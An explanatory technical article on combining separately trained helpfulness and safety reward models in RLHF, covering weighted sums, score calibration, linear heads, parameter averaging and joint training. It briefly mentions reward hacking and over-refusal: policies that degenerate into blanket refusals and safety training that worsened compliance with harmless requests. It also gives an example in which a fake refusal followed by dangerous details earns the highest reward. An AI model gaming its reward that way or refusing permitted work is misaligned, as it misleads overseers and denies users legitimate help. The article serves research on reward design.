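# Adding Reward Models in RLHF: When Separately Trained Helpfulness and Safety Scores Combine Linearly, and When They Do Not

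## Helpfulness and safety scores, weighted sums and the linearity condition

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to produce responses that people prefer. Developers collect judgements of a model's responses, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements as a numerical score, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Many developers train more than one reward model, commonly one for helpfulness, meaning how well a response does what the user asked, and one for safety or harmlessness, meaning how well it avoids harm.

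Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so the two scores have to become one. The usual method is additive scalarisation, a weighted sum with fixed weights:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ is the helpfulness score, r₂ is the safety score, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. A function f is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Is RLHF additive in this sense, so that training on two scores together gives the sum of the results of training on each?

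R trivially satisfies the linearity condition because it is defined as a weighted sum, so checking that it equals the sum of its parts only confirms the arithmetic. The condition is informative only when someone can obtain an overall score without adding up the parts, for example by asking people for one overall verdict on a response, and then compare it with the weighted sum.

### Training a reward model and a policy

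RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good sample answers. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open chat models, Meta gathered more than 1.4 million such comparisons. Its annotators also rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure.

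The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.1 when it trails by two, so the network learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong.

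The formula uses only the differences between scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore changes no predictions, so a learned score has no natural zero.

The second step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy π produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy a little towards the ones that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

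E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of a response y drawn from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, which is β times the policy's statistical distance from the reference policy π_ref, the model before reinforcement learning. That distance is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, so its penalty is about 2.3β. Meta's researchers said the penalty kept training stable and reduced reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model but low ones from people. They set β to 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

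Both steps involve nonlinear functions. The logistic function links scores to preferences, and the KL penalty contains a logarithm, so there is no reason to assume in advance that either step preserves sums.

### Why developers keep the two scores apart

A single overall preference often hides a conflict between helpfulness and safety. If a user asks for something dangerous, a detailed reply is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so an annotator who must name the better response has to settle the trade-off. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators who ranked the two separately agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, while those who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. In quality inspections, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

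Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two datasets for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. A preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger models learned them better. Developers can therefore choose whether to separate the two scores, and how completely. Meta trained two reward models because it expected a single one to struggle with the tension between helpfulness and safety, but it mixed some safety data into the helpfulness model's training and some helpfulness data into the safety model's. The helpfulness model picked the preferred response in 62.8% of Meta's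 safety comparisons, compared with 64.5% for the safety model.

Separate reward models can also score different parts of a response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the model's reasoning, and scored safety on the whole response, including the reasoning. It also trained the two reward models on different kinds of data, using 66,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness and 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe for safety.

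Training on either score alone can make the other much worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. On one dataset, training for helpfulness raised the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 9.52 but lowered the harmlessness score from 1.78 to −11.77. Training for safety raised harmlessness to 13.05 and lowered helpfulness to −7.21. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, as a reward. Its developers added a separate helpfulness model because a policy trained only for safety may degenerate into blanket refusals.

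Helpfulness and safety still conflict. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for safety improved a model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and worsened its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage worsened refusal and improved compliance.

### Adding the scores

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the weighted sum as the simplest way to combine helpfulness and safety models, but notes that helpfulness can outweigh safety. This is compensation, in which a high score on one objective makes up for a low score on the other.

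In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) added a safety reward to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The safety reward was itself a weighted sum of features, such as the probability that a response contains an apology or judgemental language. They fitted the weights so that the total would rank responses in the right order. This matters for additivity because the safety reward was fitted around the helpfulness score, so the two were not fully independent. Dai and colleagues tested a simpler combination, subtracting a harm score from a helpfulness score at seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

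Recent work still uses this set-up. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains a small model on separate helpfulness and safety rewards to test an alternative to summing them. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, adds weighted terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to the base safety term in its reward.

Many developers don't add helpfulness and safety scores together. Meta's combined reward was the safety score if the prompt looked risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset and used only the matching reward.

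### Additivity, scaling and two meanings of superposition

A function f is linear if it satisfies additivity, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and scaling, f(ax) = a f(x) for any number a, so that doubling the input doubles the output. The weighted sum of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, T(h, s) = w₁h + w₂s, satisfies both. Because T(h, s) = T(h, 0) + T(0, s), a given helpfulness score contributes the same amount to the total whatever the safety score is, and vice versa. Linearity also means that, over any fixed set of responses, the mean total is the weighted sum of the mean scores.

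The logistic function σ does not meet the linearity condition. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning a comparison, so if σ were additive, a two-point lead would give 146%, but the true figure is 88%. The product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s is not linear either, because h × 0 and 0 × s add up to zero, while h × s is generally not zero.

Physicists and engineers call the two properties together the superposition principle. In a linear circuit with two power sources, the current is the sum of the currents that each source would drive alone. Interpretability researchers use "superposition" for something unrelated, which is when a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that features share neurons. A reward model could compute an exact weighted sum with neurons that serve both objectives, or a non-additive score with neurons that each serve only one. Tanwar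 and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that nearly half of the neurons they associated with helpfulness and harmlessness belonged to both groups. This overlap may help explain why the two objectives interfere with each other inside one network, but it does not show whether the scores add. From here on, "superposition" means the principle about sums.

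### Three replies to a dual-use question

To illustrate the condition, suppose a user asks a dual-use question, one with both legitimate and harmful uses. The model could answer in full, give a safe partial answer that stays general, or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes three similar kinds of response in OpenAI's training of GPT-5. In that training, one reward model scored each response for helpfulness and another for safety, both from 0 to 1, and OpenAI multiplied the scores instead of adding them. The numbers below are invented.

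| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With equal weights, the full answer has the highest total because its helpfulness score compensates for its safety score of only 0.2. A developer might respond by doubling the weight on safety, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests, on the grounds that harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. The totals then become 1.4, 1.9 and 2.1, with the refusal highest.

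No positive weights rank the partial answer first. It scores higher than the refusal only if 0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ > 0.1w₁ + w₂, which means that w₁ must be larger than w₂. It scores higher than the full answer only if 0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ > w₁ + 0.2w₂, which means that w₁ must be smaller than about 0.86w₂. But raising the partial answer's safety score only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.85, would rank it first for any w₁ between about 0.75w₂ and 0.93w₂.

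### Where the whole can come from somewhere else

The totals in the table are sums by definition, so nothing so far shows a failure of additivity. Additivity can fail only if there is a second way to obtain the total, and RLHF has four.

The most direct is a joint human judgement. If people who see all three replies prefer the partial answer, which is roughly what OpenAI was training for on dual-use prompts, no weighted sum of the scores in the table with positive weights can reproduce their ranking. The overall judgement then contains an interaction, a part left over after the separate contributions of helpfulness and safety are added. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides data for such a comparison. It contains 166,800 preference comparisons, with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels and also single overall preferences on shared question–answer pairs, produced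 by human annotators working with AI. Overall preferences are noisier, as the agreement rates of Dai and colleagues showed, so some of any leftover will be disagreement between annotators rather than interaction. The separate labels may also lack the necessary information. Wang and colleagues note that one cannot in general tell from individual rewards whether people would judge a response good on both counts at once. They could derive a combined score only by assuming that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others.

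The sum of separate helpfulness and safety scores can also be compared with the score from a jointly trained reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models in groups of three, one on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on both, with each group starting from the same pre-trained network. The joint model is not trained on the two separate scores, so its output need not equal their sum. In their tests, the joint models were frequently less accurate than the specialists. This is evidence of interference between the objectives, but accuracy is a coarse measure here because two models can rank every pair of responses identically and still give scores that do not add.

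Once the reward, the reference policy and β are fixed, one policy maximises the KL-penalised objective. This policy can be derived mathematically for helpfulness alone, for safety alone and for their sum. The optimal policy for the sum cannot be the first two policies added together, because the probabilities in each total 1 and would add up to 2. The useful question is whether the two policies combine by some other simple rule.

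The last case is trained behaviour, which is what a model does after a real training run with imperfect reward models and a limited number of steps. Testing it is expensive because it requires training on each score alone and on the sum, then comparing the results. Existing evidence suggests that training does not respond to the weights in any simple proportion. The reward in *SAVeR²* is linear at every setting of its weights, but changing their ratio from 1:1:1 to 1:4:1 or 1:1:4 made training noticeably unstable and worsened the final scores.

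## Adding the scores of separately trained reward models

The sum of two reward models' scores is meaningful only if their zeros and units are compatible. A reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero, and its unit depends on how consistent the annotators were and how the training went. The missing zero does no harm in a plain weighted sum, but the units can determine which response scores highest.

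### The missing zero

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, and annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Adding any number C(x) that depends only on the prompt to r(x, y) therefore doesn't change how well the model fits the data, and more data of this kind can't show which C(x) is right. For example, these comparisons can't show whether a score of 3 on a cooking question is better than a score of 2 on a medical one.

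With two reward models, the weighted sum contains an extra term, w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x). This term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cannot change the ranking of those responses. It also doesn't change which policy maximises the KL-penalised objective, because it shifts the expected reward by its average over the prompts, which does not depend on the policy, and leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

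The offset C(x) can change the outcome once a developer does something other than add the scores. Suppose a filter rejects every response with a safety score below zero. It rejects a dangerous answer that scores −1, but an equally accurate reward model with C(x) = 2 for that prompt scores the same answer +1, so the filter accepts it. Meta's rule of switching to the safety score when it is below 0.15 also depends on where zero falls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends adding a calibration layer before using Bradley–Terry scores for safety gating.

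Curved functions have the same problem. The logistic function turns scores of 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73, a gap of 0.23. Adding 3 to both scores shrinks the gap to 0.03. Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to C(x), so they subtract the score of a reference response before applying their log-sigmoid transform.

Taking the lower of two scores also fails, since one model's score may be lower only because all its scores are shifted down by a constant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which studies groups of reward models trained for the same purpose, addresses this by adding a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)², the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains reward models to judge how language models call software tools, uses the same method. The penalty gives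 the models a common zero, but what that zero represents depends on which responses annotators compared. If both responses in a pair are dangerous, the penalty still pulls their midpoint towards zero, so a score of zero doesn't imply that a response is safe.

Comparing responses across prompts is harder still, because each prompt's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary amount. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models on this task and tests a partial correction that subtracts a fraction λ of each prompt's mean score. Subtracting the whole mean would treat the average response to every prompt as equally good, while subtracting nothing would leave the arbitrary shifts in place. The researchers choose λ on half of the prompts, based on how helpful the selected responses are, and apply it to the other half.

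### The unit depends on noise and training

The logistic function gives scores a unit, since each extra point multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by about 2.7. But this unit measures how strongly annotators agree, not how much the difference matters. If 99% of people find one joke slightly funnier than another, the jokes' scores should differ by 4.6. If 80% find one answer more dangerous than another, the answers' scores should differ by only 1.4, even if the danger is severe.

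Noisy labels shrink the gaps further. Suppose that 90% of people judge a cautious answer safer than a detailed one. A well-fitted safety model gives the cautious answer a lead of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now suppose that a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. The cautious answer wins only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the recorded comparisons, and its lead falls to 0.85. People's views about safety have not changed. If the detailed answer leads by 1.50 on helpfulness, though, the noise reverses the overall ranking:

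| Response | Helpfulness | Safety, clean labels | Sum | Safety, noisy labels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Cautious answer | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both sums use equal weights, so a nominal 50:50 weighting can favour either answer. Doubling the safety weight would restore the original order here, but no single multiplier can undo the noise for every pair of answers, because the noise compresses large gaps more than small ones. With a quarter of the labels flipped, even a unanimous preference appears in only 75% of comparisons. This caps the score gap at 1.10, so the noisy safety model's scores cannot reflect the full difference between a somewhat worse response and a catastrophic one.

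Training also affects the unit of a reward model's scores. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss without changing any ranking. The size of the scores then depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty against large values.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so its scores can be any increasing function of the true reward. This is enough for picking the best response with one model, but not for adding the scores of two. Stretching one model's scores preserves its own ranking but can reverse the ranking of the sum.

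Developers usually put the scores on a common scale before adding them. *ORPG* (2026), a method for training on several rewards, calibrates helpfulness and safety scores with fixed statistics from held-out data, then weights them equally. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) treats mismatched scales as the main obstacle to combining rewards, since its total includes both yes-or-no checks and continuous scores. It calculates the scaling statistics from the starting policy's responses and then freezes them, because the mean and variance of the rewards fluctuate sharply early in training.

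Putting the scores on a common scale still involves a value judgement. Dividing each score by its standard deviation makes a typical difference in safety count as much as a typical difference in helpfulness. When most prompts are innocuous, safety scores hardly vary, so this magnifies trivial differences in safety. It also doesn't guarantee that both scores influence the trained model equally. *GDPO* (2026) reports that a model often maximises the easier of two equally weighted objectives at the expense of the harder one.

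### Linear heads on shared features

In one case the addition is exact. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with a "head" that outputs one number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of features, φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. The head multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

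r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

If a helpfulness head θ₁ and a safety head θ₂ use the same features, and training leaves those features frozen, then

r₁ + r₂ = θ₁ · φ + θ₂ · φ = (θ₁ + θ₂) · φ

If two reward models apply linear heads θ₁ and θ₂ to the same features, the sum of their scores equals the score of a third linear reward model with head θ₁ + θ₂. This holds for every prompt and response, including untested ones. A single head trained on mixed data will not in general equal θ₁ + θ₂. The equality also fails if each model has fine-tuned its own features, because the two heads then multiply different quantities.

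Even when the scores add exactly, the sum can inherit the errors of the separate models. If two responses have identical features, every head gives them the same score, and no choice of weights can separate them. So if the features φ don't encode whether a chemical procedure is dangerous, the summed score can't reflect that danger.

A misleading feature can do more damage. Suppose that φ has two features, the amount of specific detail and the presence of a refusal phrase. The helpfulness head gives detail a weight of 1, and the safety head gives refusal phrases a weight of 1 because the safe responses in its training data were mostly refusals. A genuine refusal and a fully detailed dangerous answer each score 1 in total. A response that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives the dangerous details scores 2, so the worst behaviour gets the highest total even though the addition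 is accurate.

Linearity in φ is also a weaker constraint than it sounds, because the features come from a deep non-linear network. One of them might represent "detailed instructions for something dangerous", which is an interaction between detail and danger. If the network computes such a feature, a linear head can use it. The scores of the two heads still add exactly, even though neither is linear in the properties a person would name.

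### ArmoRM's 19 heads

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used this design for their reward model, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM has 19 linear heads, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity, on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter network. They fitted the heads to absolute ratings from eight datasets instead of to comparisons, so the ratings determine each head's zero point.

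A second small network, the gate, reads the features of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y)

The developers wanted safety to count heavily on prompts that could easily elicit unsafe responses, and much less on requests for help with mathematics. They found that most heads gave higher scores to long responses, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score. They chose the multiple so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

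The gate computes the 19 weights from the prompt alone, so the response cannot change them, and for any one prompt R is an ordinary weighted sum. The weights can differ between prompts, however. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 on a question about explosives and 0.1 on a question about algebra, a one-point improvement in safety adds 0.8 to the first total and 0.1 to the second. The average total over a dataset is then not a fixed weighted sum of the average scores.

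To train the gate, the developers multiplied R by a learned constant, initially set to 100, because the heads predict ratings, and differences between ratings are not in the units of the Bradley–Terry formula.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate, because ArmoRM also had different heads and training data.

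An informal audit in 2026 tested whether each head measures the quality it is named for. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the safety head scored the preferred response higher 52% of the time, and the helpfulness head 43%. On RewardBench, where many test pairs isolate one quality, the safety head reached 85%. Anthropic's data includes pairs in which annotators chose the less harmful response, which is often the less helpful one, so the poor results there are weak evidence against the heads.

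A more telling test in the audit used 200 pairs whose human ratings differed clearly on helpfulness and only slightly on four other qualities. The helpfulness head ranked 67% of them correctly, and the safety head 71%. The heads were also strongly correlated, at 0.86 between safety and honesty and 0.84 between safety and harmlessness. Yet their weight vectors were close to perpendicular, and overlap between the vectors explained only 28% of the variation in these correlations. Most of the rest probably comes from the features the heads share.

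If four heads largely measure the same thing, adding their scores counts it four times, and a developer who raises the weight on safety also rewards whatever else the safety head responds to. The arithmetic is still exact, but the heads' labels poorly describe what is being added.

### Choosing the components and the weights

ArmoRM's developers needed ratings for each quality. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues extract reward heads from ordinary comparisons instead. For each of 550,000 pairs, they subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. They then use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a reward head in what they call a Decomposed Reward Model.

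Any linear head θ is exactly a weighted sum of such components, k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + …, where the k's are coefficients. To fit a new preference, Luo and colleagues keep the top 100 components and set their coefficients using 5 to 15 example comparisons, giving more weight to components that predict the examples well. With a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 73.3% for a single trained head to 81.4% on RewardBench, and from 71.4% to 90.0% on a second benchmark covering qualities such as humour and scientific rigour.

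The safety results are less impressive. On RewardBench's safety questions, Decomposed Reward Models scored slightly lower than combinations of randomly chosen heads fitted to the same number of examples. The scores were 78.3% and 80.0% with the small model, and 88.5% and 90.3% with a larger model, whose single trained head scored 89.1%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they give no reason to think the method found a distinct safety component.

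Exact decomposition could not have shown this, because any complete set of directions, even a random one, can reproduce any head exactly. Perpendicular directions also need not correspond to separate human concepts. In the smaller model, for example, the same head best predicted both user-friendliness and humour. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each head represents, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

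The other problem is choosing the weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, propose a formula called ENCORE. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and calculated the entropy H of each rule's ratings. Entropy is low when nearly all the ratings are the same and high when they spread evenly over many values. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96. ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to

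exp(−H_k / τ), with τ = 2 by default

A rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.6 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. The weights are the same for every prompt, so the total is a plain weighted sum.

On RewardBench's safety questions, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a learned gate like ArmoRM's. Roughly three-quarters of ENCORE's lead over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where it scored 91.9% against 79.4%. On the other four, the two methods were within two points of each other. The gate beat equal weights by only half a point, which suggests that prompt-dependent weights add little when every component concerns safety.

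A rule with low entropy can still be unreliable, since it could always rate the worse response higher. A rule whose ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1 could also track people's preferences perfectly, but the mathematical argument for ENCORE excludes this case because it depends on the assumption that a high-entropy rule is effectively guessing. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight. According to the paper's appendix, such ratings are unlikely. They would add the same amount to every response's total, so the ranking would not change, but they would take weight from the other rules and shrink the differences between totals. In training with a KL penalty, that has the same effect as raising β.

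### Averaging the parameters of two networks

Developers fine-tune every layer of most reward models, so the models share no frozen features and their heads cannot simply be added. A developer can run both models and add their outputs, but this doubles the compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that needs less compute, for reward models trained on the same preferences. The method averages the corresponding parameters of several networks to produce a single network, which is then used as the reward model.

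There is no obvious reason for this to work, since a network's output is a highly non-linear function of its parameters. The justification is that any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the parameters of two reward models, let ψ̄ be their average, and let δ = (ψ₁ − ψ₂)/2. Then

r(ψ₁) ≈ r(ψ̄) + ∇r · δ
r(ψ₂) ≈ r(ψ̄) − ∇r · δ

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. When we average the two lines, the gradient terms cancel and leave r(ψ̄), the score from the averaged network. The error that remains is proportional to the square of the distance between the models, so halving the distance cuts it to about a quarter. For equal weights, the sum of the two scores is roughly twice the score from the averaged network.

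The approximation depends on the models' parameters staying close together. They often do when the networks are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, but averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random starting point. Networks with different architectures have no matching parameters to average. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) identifies constant gradients during training as a sufficient condition for this kind of averaging to preserve performance. The network then acts as a linear function of its parameters, like the heads on frozen features.

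Ramé and colleagues tested pairs of reward models that judged summaries. The models in a pair differed in training time, data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. On 92,000 new comparisons, averaging the models' parameters gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging their outputs. Similar accuracy does not prove that the scores match. Every model was also trained on the same preferences, so the experiment did not test a helpfulness model paired with a safety model. *Rewarded soups* (2023) extends the approximate equivalence of the two methods to models trained on different rewards, but assumes that their parameters remain close.

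When 25% of the training labels were flipped, the parameter-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and did better on new data than the output-averaged one. The proposed explanation uses a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging many models' outputs gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging their parameters gives it p², because the feature is scaled by p in each layer. With parameter averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn has a weight of 0.81, and one that 20% learn has a weight of 0.04. Reducing the weight of features that few runs learn helps if those features are mostly memorised errors.

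The same mechanism could be harmful when the models have different objectives. In the simplified network, if a safety model has learned a feature that a helpfulness model has not, averaging their outputs leaves the feature with half its original weight, while averaging their parameters leaves it with a quarter. Parameter averaging would therefore weaken the features that distinguish the two models more than output averaging would. Nobody has shown that this happens in large reward models, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that WARM's results carry over to models with different objectives.

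Unequal weights can make the error worse by giving the more heavily weighted network too much influence on the output. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that, for separately trained wide networks, mixing parameters with weights λ and 1 − λ can act like mixing outputs with weights proportional to λᴸ and (1 − λ)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, a 60:40 mixture of parameters would act like a 98:2 mixture of outputs.

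No form of averaging removes an error that all the models share. Ramé and colleagues note that if every reward model favours long summaries, the averaged model probably will too.

### Intermediate values that neither source supports

Adding heads and averaging networks both assume that a point between two reward functions is a sensible compromise. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) question this assumption for rewards that are linear in features, where the addition itself is exact. They consider two sources that disagree because at least one is wrong about what a person wants.

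One of their examples is an assistant booking a flight for Alice. Alice has asked for the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she usually chose cheap flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The prices are toy numbers:

| Flight | Reward from her request | Reward from her past choices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
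| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

Alice's request points to the $9 flight and her past choices point to the $1 flight, but the sum selects the $2 flight. That may be a good compromise, but it could be wrong if Alice has an urgent meeting and her past choices are irrelevant. Adding the rewards turns conflicting evidence into a precise preference for weighing dollars and hours equally, which neither her request nor her past choices showed. The researchers would keep several possible rewards under consideration and have the assistant ask Alice.

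A second example shows that maximising a sum of rewards can lose a feature that maximising either reward alone would produce. One source rewards only the first of three features, and the other rewards only the second. Maximising either reward alone leads to a state in which the third feature equals 1, but maximising the sum leads to a state in which it equals 0. The same could happen with language models. If the most helpful response and the safest response both contain an honest warning, but neither reward model's score depends on the warning, the response with the highest total might not contain one.

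Whether this is a fault depends on whether the original rewards are correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of correctly specified utilities gives a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no alternative improves one utility without lowering another. If both rewards are accurate, the $2 flight is a legitimate trade-off. But if one source gives a feature its correct weight of 3 and the other wrongly gives it 0, the average is 1.5, which is also wrong.

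The scale of the rewards also matters when they are added. In a small simulated kitchen, the researchers gave toast a reward of 1 in one reward source and varied the reward for cake in the other between 0.01 and 0.7. They wanted the agent to make dough, which keeps both options open, but with the summed reward it made toast every time.

Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for rewards whose resulting behaviour is a mixture of the behaviours that the two sources lead to. This guarantees that, by the true reward, the outcome is never worse than following the worse of the two sources. But no mixture of the $1 and $9 flights produces the $2 flight, even if Alice would have liked that one best. The method also relies on simulating behaviour in a small, fully known environment, and the researchers leave scaling it up to future work.

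## Training one reward model on both objectives

A developer can also pool the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and train a single reward model on them. The Bradley–Terry loss gives no reason to expect this model's score, r_joint, to equal r₁ + r₂, the sum of the scores from separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, even up to a constant for each prompt. This is because on pooled data the loss averages probabilities instead of adding scores.

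### Averaging probabilities

Suppose that many annotators compare responses A and B. A share α of them judge helpfulness, on which A leads by Δ₁, and the rest judge safety, on which A leads by Δ₂. The fraction of comparisons that A wins is

P = α σ(Δ₁) + (1 − α) σ(Δ₂)

The loss is lowest when the joint model gives A a lead of log(P / (1 − P)). If half the annotators judge each quality, the leads are:

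| Helpfulness lead | Safety lead | Sum | Joint model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −5 | −4 | −0.54 |

In the first row, 88% of each group choose A, so 88% of all annotators do, and the lead stays at 2. Halving the sum would match this row but not the second or the fourth. In the fourth row, the joint model scores B only about half a point higher than A, even though A is far less safe.

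When equal shares of the annotators judge helpfulness and safety, the joint model favours the same response as the sum, but with unequal shares it may not. If 70% of the annotators judge helpfulness and A leads by one point in helpfulness, A wins at least 0.7 × 0.73 = 51% of the comparisons, so the joint model ranks A first however dangerous it is. A weighted sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would rank B first once B's safety lead passed 2.33 points.

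Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed the case of more than two responses. They treat the quality that the annotator judged as "hidden context", which affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that, given unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally likely to appear, the joint model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating another response.

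If annotators always choose the better response on the quality they are judging, the Borda count is a weighted average of two percentile ranks, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example, if half the annotators judge each quality, the full answer, the safe partial answer and the refusal all tie. The full answer is first on helpfulness and last on safety, the refusal is the reverse, and the partial answer is second on both. The three would still tie if the full answer's safety score fell from 0.2 to −100.

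The problem comes more from the comparisons than from the pooling. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average utility, which is a weighted sum. They also prove that no method can always recover this average, or even the ranking it implies, from comparisons alone.

### When the prompt gives away the objective

The calculation so far assumes that both groups of annotators judge the same prompts. But in the dataset that made mixed training a research problem, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers write their own prompts, so requests for help mostly came with helpfulness labels and attempts to provoke harmful responses came with harmlessness labels. The share α is therefore close to 1 for a question about cooking and close to 0 for a question about bombs.

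A model that can distinguish kinds of prompt can therefore learn to switch between objectives. Bai and colleagues suggest that their joint models may do this, first classifying the data and then choosing a score accordingly. If so, the failure of additivity is desirable on a question about bombs, because r_joint would be close to r₂, while r₁ + r₂ would still include a helpfulness score that is higher for detailed instructions.

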